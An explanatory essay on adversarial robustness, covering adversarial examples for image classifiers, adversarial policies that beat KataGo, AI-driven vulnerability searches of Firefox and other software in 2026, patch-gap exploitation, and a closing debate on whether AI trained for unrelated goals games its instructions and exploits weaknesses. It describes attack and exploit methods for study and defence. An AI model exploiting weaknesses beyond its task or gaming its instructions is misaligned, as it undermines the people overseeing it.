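Since 2013, researchers have had practical methods for finding slightly altered pictures that an image classifier gets wrong. They have also searched for the worst cases of other trained systems, including programs that play Go better than any person. Most of these systems do very well on ordinary inputs, so the experiments test whether good average-case performance comes with good worst-case performance.

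### Image classifiers

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which its makers tune on examples until its answers are mostly right. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained several networks to read handwritten digits and tested larger ones that recognize photographs. They had full access to each network, so they could calculate how changing any pixel would affect its answer. They then altered the pixels to push the network towards a wrong answer, keeping the total change small, and called the resulting images adversarial examples.

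The method worked on every picture tested. One digit-reading program misread only 1.5% of new digits and none of the digits in its training set. The method's changes of about 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, were enough to make it misread the whole training set. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel, more than four times as large, made it misread 4.3% of the digits. Noise of 1 per pixel made the digits hard for a person to read, but the program still read about half of them correctly.

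Szegedy and colleagues then split a training set of 60,000 digits in half and trained one network on each half. They altered digits to fool the first network and strengthened the alterations to 0.1 per pixel. The second network got 43% of these digits wrong, while random noise of the same size caused errors on 2.7%. An attacker can therefore sometimes fool a network without access to it, by developing the alterations on another network trained for the same task.

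Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the errors lie in pockets that are extremely rare but scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Ford and colleagues' geometric argument from the last section doesn't require such pockets. They see adversarial examples as the ordinary errors nearest to a given input.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave a different explanation in 2019. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) summarizes it as the view that networks exploit features that predict the right answer without causing it, and that people may be much less sensitive to those features. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by altering pictures until a network misread them, labelling each picture with the network's wrong answer, and training a new network on the result. The labels look wrong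 to a person, but the new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also predict those labels in ordinary pictures.

Both explanations can be true, since one concerns how close the errors are and the other concerns which patterns lead to them. But they have different consequences for other systems. Ford and colleagues' argument does not depend on how a system came to make errors, while the argument from non-human features applies to systems that learned from examples and picked up whatever patterns helped. This second argument also explains the results with the two halves of the training set, because networks that train on similar pictures will pick up similar patterns.

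The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, describes how attackers and defenders have responded to each other. Defenders trained networks against attacks that change a picture in one step. Attackers then used several steps, defenders answered with defensive distillation, and attackers broke that too.

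RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defences by running the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every entry. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cats and ships, and lets the attacks change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) reports that the best entry got 93.6% of the unaltered pictures right and 75.28% under attack. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand categories, the best entry got 78.8% right without an attack and 62.12% under attack, although the limit on each change was half as large. In both cases the attacks overturned about a fifth of the answers that the network otherwise got right. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what defenders could do now.

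Hardening also makes networks less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, and the hardened ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Unlike a keyed checksum, this defence makes the system worse at its intended task.

More computing power would help only up to a point. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on data of varying quantity and quality, and fitted formulas to the results. Their best network reached 73.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, then the record. The formulas predict that accuracy will level off near 90% however large the network. Even with unlimited data, matching human accuracy would take roughly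 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024.

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of the shortfall came from the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that their best network had got wrong. Assuming they would have got all the others right, they scored 90.46% on average. In 727 of the 2,629 pictures, the attack had changed the image so much that it no longer clearly showed its original subject, and some of these clearly showed something else. Leaving out those 727 raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so the flaw in the test explains why nobody can score 100% but not why the network does worse than people. The human scores come from only three judges, all from the team itself, and the attacks were designed to fool the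 network, not people.

RobustBench covers only small changes to existing pictures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, instead generated new pictures. They assigned each of two hardened classifiers a different answer, such as "lion" and "race car". Using only the classifiers' outputs, a search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator until each classifier favoured its assigned answer. Sixty people chose between the two answers for 1,008 such pictures.

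Each of the four classifiers agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other people predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' figures had to average 50%, because the two classifiers being compared always disagree and exactly one of them matches whatever the person chooses. A fairer comparison uses 17 hardened classifiers that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Training these classifiers against small changes had evidently not taught them to judge unusual pictures as people do.

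### Go

Go is a more favourable test for the defender. Programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs train against an opponent that tries to win. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned mostly by playing itself. It chooses moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions. At 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

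In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could give the copy any position and see its output, but they did not use the numbers inside the network. The adversary used the copy to predict KataGo's replies and learned only from its own moves. It began against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

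The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo and beat it in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 positions per move. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour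 per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but people could copy its strategy. A member of the team who is a Go expert studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine free stones, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the strategy against four more strong programs: ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

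Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. KataGo's training was a kind of adversarial search, since its opponent was always trying to beat it, but the opponent was a copy of KataGo with the same blind spot. Surviving past attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety if all the attackers had similar habits.

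KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the dangerous ring. The adversary's wins fell steadily, and it lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. After that, it won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network, even when the network examined 4,096 positions per move.

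In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained fresh attackers against each. The first was the developer's approach of adding ring positions to KataGo's training, which by then had run for much longer. For the second, they ran nine rounds of training an adversary to beat KataGo and then training KataGo to beat that adversary. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, because they suspected that the blind spot might come from the way KataGo's network works up from small patches of the board. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by FAR.AI, the nonprofit research institute behind much of it.

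| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network, same attacker | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring | 512 | 81% |
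| Same network, same attacker | ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Same network, last attacker from the nine rounds | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the two-stone gift, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. The attacker that found this used 6% as much computing as KataGo's training. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds used less than 5% and had no access to the versions from earlier rounds.

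The defences did help. After nine rounds KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had already met, and the 4% in the table shows that an attack which works against a hurried defender can fail against a careful one. Tseng and colleagues found that stopping any particular attack takes less computing than finding it. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. They think it may be possible to protect a Go program completely by training it on enough different attacks, if somebody finds a way to generate them with less computing. But the defended programs did not learn to handle the ring in general. They had new trouble with each small change in its shape, while people who know about the ring can easily defend against all its versions.

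The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so it's unclear how well current Go programs would do. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) gives newer evidence from much smaller games, in which the attacker removes some of the moves available to a program that learned by self-play. In several versions of a simplified poker game, removing well-chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones when the game had 50 possible situations, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. The programs did not recover with further training. This attacker has more power than a Go opponent, who can't forbid a legal move. Still, in this family of games, the advantage of choosing which moves to remove grew with the size of the game, as we would expect if the world is fragile. Tseng and colleagues report that large language models also fail badly on inputs designed to defeat them.

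### People as targets

If people were immune to adversarial examples, the weakness might belong to particular machines and not to complex systems in general. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) was an early experiment that altered pictures to fool several machine classifiers at once. The classifiers first processed each picture in a way that imitated the early stages of human sight. The altered pictures also swayed people who saw them only briefly.

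In one experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues briefly showed 38 people altered pictures and asked them to choose between the true category and the one the alteration favoured. For comparison, they used the same alteration upside down, which is equally strong but hardly fools machines. The upright alteration raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points, an effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The alterations were larger than usual, changing each colour by up to 32 of its 256 levels.

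In three further experiments, with about 390 people each, viewers had unlimited time and saw much smaller changes, some of only 2 levels. They compared two versions of one picture and said which looked more like, for example, a cat. They chose the version that the machines rated higher about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The effect was reliable but small, and it appeared only because the visible subject of the picture did not determine the answer.

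Some psychologists have asked whether people can guess how a machine will mislabel a picture, rather than whether the picture fools them. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people do this well across many kinds of pictures. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people's agreement with the machine fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of pictures and possible answers.

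Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect. They could not look inside a human brain, so they used neural networks as stand-ins for human sight and altered pictures to change the networks' answers. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed. Each picture had 150,528 values, and each alteration, treated as a vector, had a length of at most 30. Random noise of that size leaves people's answers unchanged.

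When Gaziv and colleagues altered pictures using an ordinary network, the changes hardly affected people. When they used a hardened network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the picture's original category. When they aimed at a particular wrong animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The results were much the same at viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, and the method also worked on photographs from the internet.

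Whether these people were fooled is open to dispute. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that no proper adversarial examples for humans are known. It distinguishes them from visual illusions and ambiguous pictures because adversarial examples can be made from any picture. Gaziv and colleagues' method comes close to meeting that condition. A stronger objection is that adding visible dog-like features to a picture of a bird may make it partly a picture of a dog, as happened with some of Bartoldson and colleagues' pictures. On this evidence, human vision can be influenced, but it takes much larger changes than an undefended network does. We also learn little from experiments with pictures about changing people's beliefs, which persuasion trials test more directly.

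### Fixed targets and free tries

The attackers in most of these experiments had a target that did not change, as many tries as they could pay for, and nothing to lose if they failed. Attackers elsewhere often lack these advantages. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and that each failure gives the defenders a chance *d* of catching the attacker for good. The chance that he succeeds before they catch him is

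*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*).

If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and defenders catch the attacker after one failure in ten, his chance of succeeding before he is caught is about 1%. If he could keep trying without being caught, he would eventually succeed.

But an attacker can make his failed attempts on a copy. If practice raises *q* to 0.9, his chance against the real system is about 99%, even though the defenders are no less watchful. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a Go program, whether commercial or open-source, has the kind of access they used. A company that releases the same fixed version of a product to everyone also gives every attacker a target that doesn't change. The Go expert's wins on the public server show that a method found on an open copy can work on a system that the attacker can't inspect.

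Practising on a copy helps more when the copy closely resembles the target. Without further training, the ring adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, far fewer than against KataGo. Gaziv and colleagues found that their ordinary network was a nearly useless stand-in for human sight, while their hardened one was good. Software is the easiest case, because an attacker can often install the same program the victim uses. Someone who wants to attack a country's economy can practise only on a simulation, which may leave out whatever would stop the real attack.

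Defenders can use copies too, and they can change the target while an attacker is still learning. None of the Go defences changed during an attack, although Tseng and colleagues suggest this as a way forward. Defenders can also put different kinds of checks around a system. Any competent amateur watching KataGo's games could have given a warning about the ring. A second Go program might have been much less useful, since at least five strong programs had the same weakness.

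## What AI searches of widely used software found in 2026

In 2026 AI companies and software makers used AI to search widely used programs for security flaws far more thoroughly than anyone had before. Much of the code was years or decades old, and skilled people had tested it for most of that time. The year was close to a natural experiment because the software changed little from month to month while the search became much stronger.

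### Firefox

Web browsers constantly run code from strangers, so attackers have always had good reasons to study them. Mozilla employs people to attack its browser, Firefox, and has long relied on fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for crashes.

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic describe the first large AI search in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. In two weeks, their model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic's researchers went through nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports in all.

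Mozilla then built its own system and used it with a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how each copy of the model was told to find a bug in one file and build a test case that triggered it. Running the test case showed whether the bug was real. Mozilla had tried older models without this step, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful.

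Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. One had been in the code for 20 years and another for 15. A third arose because Firefox stored the height of a table cell, in rows, in a field that could hold numbers only up to 65,535, so a table with more rows could overflow it. Fuzzers had missed this bug for years because a randomly generated page hardly ever contains such a table, much as random inputs miss the bad ones in the one-kilobyte example.

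Mozilla's monthly totals help separate the effect of the new method from a general increase in effort. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month during 2025, 60 to 70 in both February and March, and 423 in April. Apart from the 271, April's total included 41 bugs that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found in other ways. About 37 of those 111 came from fuzzing and other older techniques. The older techniques were therefore finding at least as many bugs as before, and AI models account for most of the jump.

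In November, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla rated them high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that the model also helped show that 30 flaws Mozilla already knew about were more serious than people had thought.

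| Search of Firefox | Fixes or report | Bugs | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February, Firefox 148 | 22 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, Firefox 150 | 271 | 180 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | 81 | 81 |

Mozilla rated 80 of the other Mythos Preview bugs moderate and 11 low. A high rating means ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Mozilla usually assigns it when a test produces a dangerous kind of memory error, without trying to build an exploit, so the rating does not mean that anyone has a working attack.

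One such bug is seldom enough to take over a computer. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker generally needs one flaw to control that process and another to get out of it. Mozilla had also removed one escape route altogether, after outside researchers kept finding clever ways to use it. In Mozilla's logs, the models tried this route many times and failed. Removing the route is an example of the security mindset in Yudkowsky's stricter sense, and the defense held up against a search that found hundreds of other flaws.

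AI has also become better at turning a flaw into a working attack. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber known vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system. The model reproduced 1,724 of them and built working exploits for 948, each of which lets a program already on the machine gain more control than it should have. An earlier OpenAI model with the same tools built 166. A full attack on a browser is harder, but it would be unwise to assume that most of Firefox's high-rated bugs were harmless.

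### Other software

Google also fixed 1,072 security bugs in the two versions of Chrome it released in June, compared with 1,036 in the previous 23 versions together, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). The Taiwanese news article *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) gives a lower record figure for June, 429, which may count only some of these fixes.

Anthropic had also found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in well-tested open-source software by early March. Mythos Preview then flagged thousands of possible flaws in the major operating systems and browsers. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), these included long-lived bugs in OpenBSD, which Coral held up as an example of careful development.

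Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, gives wider figures. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Attackers had used 141 different vulnerabilities by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Half of the vulnerabilities that AI found could let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*).

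Some of the growth in disclosures comes from changes in counting. Mozilla used to publish one entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for a group of memory bugs that its own staff had found. The 316 bugs its staff found for Firefox 150 appeared as three entries. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each bug, and they warn that the catalogue's totals are not a reliable measure of security. Companies don't have to list flaws they discover themselves. The monthly figures for Firefox fixes are better evidence because Mozilla counted individual bugs throughout.

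### Sparse or dense

These searches support the claim that old, well-tested software contains many flaws that a better searcher can find. They don't yet show whether fixing the flaws makes much difference. Security researchers, including Schneier, have long framed this as the question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense.

If a program has 300 serious flaws and its developers fix 270, an attacker must look for the remaining 30, most of which are probably hard to find. If it has 30,000, fixing 270 removes less than 1% of them, and a flaw that an attacker finds at random will almost always be unfixed. Enough searching will therefore repair a program with few flaws, but defenders can fix bugs for years in a program with many flaws and barely hinder attackers.

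In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Eric Rescorla (2004) studied public records of vulnerabilities in several operating systems. If developers were running out of flaws to find, the rate of discovery in a given version should fall over time. Rescorla could not rule out that it stayed constant, and he questioned whether finding and disclosing flaws was worth the effort.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) traced vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years to the version in which each first appeared. Of these, 62% were already present when the period began. Reports of the old flaws became less frequent, so repair was working, but slowly. Half of them lasted at least 2.6 years after the period began. OpenBSD's developers were unusually careful, so other software may well have improved more slowly.

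Two studies from 2017 measured how often different people find the same flaw. If they rarely do, fixing a flaw you have found rarely takes one away from an attacker. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND, used data on more than 200 exploits that their owners had kept secret. The underlying flaws went undisclosed for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders found only about 5.7% of a given stock in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android phones and a widely used encryption library. It estimated that people independently rediscover 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year.

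The difference is unsurprising because people who report bugs to the same company often use similar tools on the same code, while the owners of secret exploits have a reason to prefer flaws that others will miss. Both results depend on how hard people were searching, so a low rate of rediscovery may mean either that there are a great many flaws or that few people are searching.

### Estimating how many are left

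Ecologists face the same difficulty when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch. Bug hunters can use this method, called capture-recapture, if two searches examine the same code independently.

Suppose the first search finds 100 bugs, the second finds 80, and 40 bugs appear on both lists. The second search found 40% of the bugs that the first had found. If it also found 40% of all the bugs, its 80 bugs are 40% of the total, which must be 200. In general, the estimate is

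*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the two searches found and *m* is the overlap.

If only 4 bugs were on both lists, the estimate would be 100 × 80 / 4 = 2,000. The searches together found 140 bugs in the first case and 176 in this one, so the two development teams would have similar numbers of bugs to fix. But an estimated 60 bugs would remain unfound in the first case, and more than 1,800 in the second.

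The estimate is too low when the searches have the same blind spots. If there were 200 bugs that both searches could detect and 1,800 that neither could, the overlap would still be about 40 and the estimate would still be 200, although the true number would be 2,000. Smaller differences in how easy bugs are to detect also lower the estimate, because both searches find the easy ones and the overlap is larger than it would be by chance. AI models that learned from similar text and code probably share many habits, just as several strong Go programs shared a weakness. The estimate is too high if two teams divide the files between them, because their lists will hardly overlap.

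The three counts for Firefox can't go into this formula, because Mozilla fixed each batch of bugs, so later searches could not find them again. Ecologists have another method for fish that they catch and remove. If two equal efforts catch *c*₁ and then *c*₂ fish, the lake originally held about *c*₁² / (*c*₁ − *c*₂).

For the high-rated bugs of April and November, this gives

180² / (180 − 81) ≈ 327.

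The two searches found 261 of these, so about 66 would be left. But the efforts were not equal. Different companies used different models and amounts of computing power, and Mozilla fixed many other bugs in between. Applied to February and April, when the count rose from 14 to 180, the formula gives a negative number of bugs. A better model can find bugs that its predecessor could not, so a fall in the count is good news only if the next model doesn't raise it again.

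Mozilla or another developer could run a cleaner test, at low cost by the standards of this work, by giving two very different AI systems the same frozen copy of a program and comparing the flaws they find before fixing any. The resulting estimate of the total number of flaws would still be a minimum, but a small overlap would be strong evidence that flaws are dense.

### Whether the defects are finite

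When Firefox 150 came out, Mozilla concluded in *The zero-days are numbered* that "The defects are finite" and that developers can finally find them all. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about.) Mozilla argued that attackers have depended on a gap between what machines could find cheaply and what a skilled person could find in months of work. It said Mythos Preview closed that gap, since Mozilla had seen no kind of human-discoverable flaw that the model could not find. Mozilla also had not seen the model find any flaw that an elite human researcher would have missed. It expects this to continue because Firefox has a modular design that people can reason about.

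Later finds in the same code are consistent with the claim, but they show that it settles little. In May Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. On 30 September new versions of Chrome and Firefox fixed more than 100 vulnerabilities between them, some of which could have let an attacker run code or escape the sandbox (Arghire 2026, *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities*). Braun and Kerschbaumer, who work on Firefox's security, wrote in November that they were still finding bugs with AI, and OpenAI's 81 came a few days later.

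Any program of finite length has a finite number of bugs, so what matters is how many there are and how fast that number grows. Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit that runs security services for the web, makes this point in the group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026). Each fix lowers the count by one, but any change to the code, including a fix, can add a new flaw.

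A simple calculation shows what to expect. Suppose developers add *b* flaws a month and their searches find a fraction *f* of all the flaws present. The number left after each month's search settles at

*b* × (1 − *f*) / *f*.

If a browser gains 20 new flaws a month and each month's search finds 10% of the flaws present, the number left settles at about 180. If each search finds half, it settles at 20. In both cases the developers end up finding 20 flaws a month, as many as they add, so we should see a steady stream of fixes whether the browser is nearly clean or still has many flaws.

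The age of the flaws is more informative. If most flaws found in late 2026 are in new code, the supply of old flaws is shrinking, and Mozilla can address new ones by checking changes before they go in, as it plans to. If each new model keeps finding 15-year-old bugs, many old flaws remain. Dating each flaw, as Ozment and Schechter did, would show which is happening.

Mozilla also says its view depends on people being able to follow the code. If AI writes so much of it that they no longer can, the bugs may become more complex as fast as the searchers improve.

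### When both sides search harder

Attackers can use AI too, so defenders' progress has to be weighed against theirs. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that in some contests, when both sides increase their investment together, the increase helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In a ground invasion, for example, a small defending army leaves long stretches of border unguarded, which a small attacking army can cross, but when both armies are large, the defender can cover the whole front. They proposed that searches for software vulnerabilities can follow the same pattern.

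A simplified version of their argument uses a program with *N* flaws. The attacker finds each flaw with probability *a* and the defender with probability *d*, independently, and the defender fixes everything he finds at once. The number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is on average

*N* × *a* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose an attacker and a defender search independently, and equally well, for the 200 flaws in a piece of software. The attacker can use the flaws he finds that the defender misses. If each finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has 18 he can use. That number rises to 50 when each finds half, then falls to 18 at 90% and 2 at 99%. But an attacker may need only one flaw. At 99% he still has at least one usable flaw about 86% of the time, and his chance drops to 18% only when each side finds 99.9%.

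Layered defenses make the defender's task easier. If the attacker also needs one of 20 flaws in the sandbox, and both sides again find 99% of them, he has only an 18% chance of having one the defender missed, and about a 16% chance of having both kinds of flaw he needs. The defender's task is harder when a program has more flaws. With 2,000 flaws, the attacker would still have about 20 to use even if both sides found 99%.

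If both sides keep improving and flaws are not too dense, AI search should eventually favour the defender. The events of 2026 fit an early or a late stage of this process equally well, because nobody knows what fraction of the flaws have been found. The model's arithmetic is also much more plausible than its assumptions that repair is free, immediate and reaches every user.

### The cost of repair

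People have to check each report, then write, review and release a fix. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring. According to 何, security fixes took up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort in November, compared with about 10% a year earlier. If that share fell back towards 10% while strong searches continued, it would suggest that old bugs were running out.

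Pesoli and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has moved from finding bugs to dealing with them. Their accounting divides the total cost of a search by the number of genuine flaws rather than the number of reports. An invented case shows why this matters. A model produces 1,000 reports at $20 each, and one in five is genuine. An engineer who costs $100 an hour spends an hour checking each report and eight hours on each genuine flaw. The total is

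$20,000 + $100,000 + $160,000 = $280,000,

or $1,400 for each of the 200 flaws fixed. Free AI would cut this only to $1,300. If four reports in five were genuine, 250 reports would be enough to find the same 200 flaws, and the cost would be $950. Test cases that prove a bug is real therefore save the defenders more than cheaper computing would.

Attackers don't face most of these problems. They can ignore a flaw that is awkward to use, and they needn't worry about breaking the program for everyone else. 何 reports that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, warned that the volume of AI-found flaws could lead to more outages if companies handle it badly. Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, is more hopeful and thinks AI has let his team fix flaws before criminals could use them.

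### The patch gap

A fix protects only the people who have installed it. During the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it, the fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, say this makes flaws with public fixes in some ways more dangerous than unknown ones.

In the past, an expert needed some time to work back from a fix to an attack, and many users had updated by then. Attempting this now costs less. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that follows AI progress, ran an experiment on the patch gap with six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Even if Mozilla released a new version every two weeks, spending that much on every release would cost an attacker about $26,000 a year.

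Attackers may not need to see a fix to exploit a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy, who knew only roughly what a flaw was about and found that his AI agents could work out how to exploit it before the patch was public. Open-source projects often discuss a flaw privately until a fix is ready, a practice that depends on hints being of little use to outsiders.

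Google's analysts attributed the rise in exploited flaws in its September figures to quick attacks on selected high-risk vulnerabilities, not to a surge in new zero-days. In one case, an AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust software. The search was a success for defenders until attackers began using the flaw. Criminals leave most known flaws alone, but Google saw one group using this one within four days of its public disclosure and five more within a week.

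How much attackers' speed matters depends on how quickly users update. Suppose that every three days, half of a browser's remaining unpatched users install a fix. About 4% of users are still exposed when the exploit is ready if an attacker takes two weeks to build it, compared with 79% if he takes one day. Users then spend about 20 times as many total days exposed to the faster attacker's exploit.

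Cutting the time to an exploit from two weeks to one day makes little difference to equipment that people rarely update. If half the remaining owners of some router install a fix every 90 days, about 90% are still exposed when an exploit arrives after two weeks, and 99% when it arrives after one day. These owners were already easy targets before AI. Even when attackers take two weeks, the owners' total exposure is more than 30 times that of the browser's users when attackers take one day. Faster exploits therefore add the most risk for users who had been fairly safe, but slow updates remain the larger problem overall.

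In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Mozilla comes close to meeting this condition. It moved to a faster release cycle in September, and it keeps the details of fixed bugs private until most users have updated.

Aas guesses that projects with money and motivation could remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. He expects the great majority of projects that lack either one to be extremely vulnerable, and he adds that some can't get updates to their users in a reasonable time. A few projects chose their tools and tested their code so well that AI finds hardly any flaws in them. For the rest, Aas recommends cheaper AI audits and a gradual move to programming languages that rule out whole classes of error,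 since some teams would never catch up by fixing flaws one at a time.

Defenders have had some warning because the companies with the strongest models restrict who can use them. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as preparation time. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and strip out its safeguards. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's estimate that this lag has shrunk from between six and ten months at the start of 2025 to four or five. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's set of 70 security tasks. Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, so a project that had not searched its own code by then faced attackers who could download a model about as capable on those tasks.

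## Whether capable AI systems look for weaknesses without being asked

The AI systems that found hundreds of flaws in Firefox had been told to look for them. People can also direct such systems at targets for bad reasons, but the fragile-world view usually includes a further claim, that an AI working towards an unrelated goal will search its surroundings for weaknesses to exploit whenever one would help. Writers on AI risk argued about this for years with few cases to go on, until several appeared in 2026.

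### Whether training creates an adversary

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to applying intuitions from computer security to AI training. Network defenders face opponents who study their defences and adapt. Pope pointed out that the mathematical laws governing training are not "thinking back". He agreed that an AI with the wrong aims would be thinking back, and that a security mindset would then be appropriate. But he thought the important work came earlier, in building systems that don't game their instructions, and that developers had made enormous progress on it. Models first trained on a lot of text, for instance, are better at inferring what a small set of examples should teach them.

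A commenter replied that training may be neutral, but it searches possible programs for one that scores well, and the result depends on the scoring rule and examples that developers choose. The commenter thought most choices would produce an AI with the wrong aims, so developers need the security mindset when choosing. Neither side had measurements of how easily ordinary training goes wrong.

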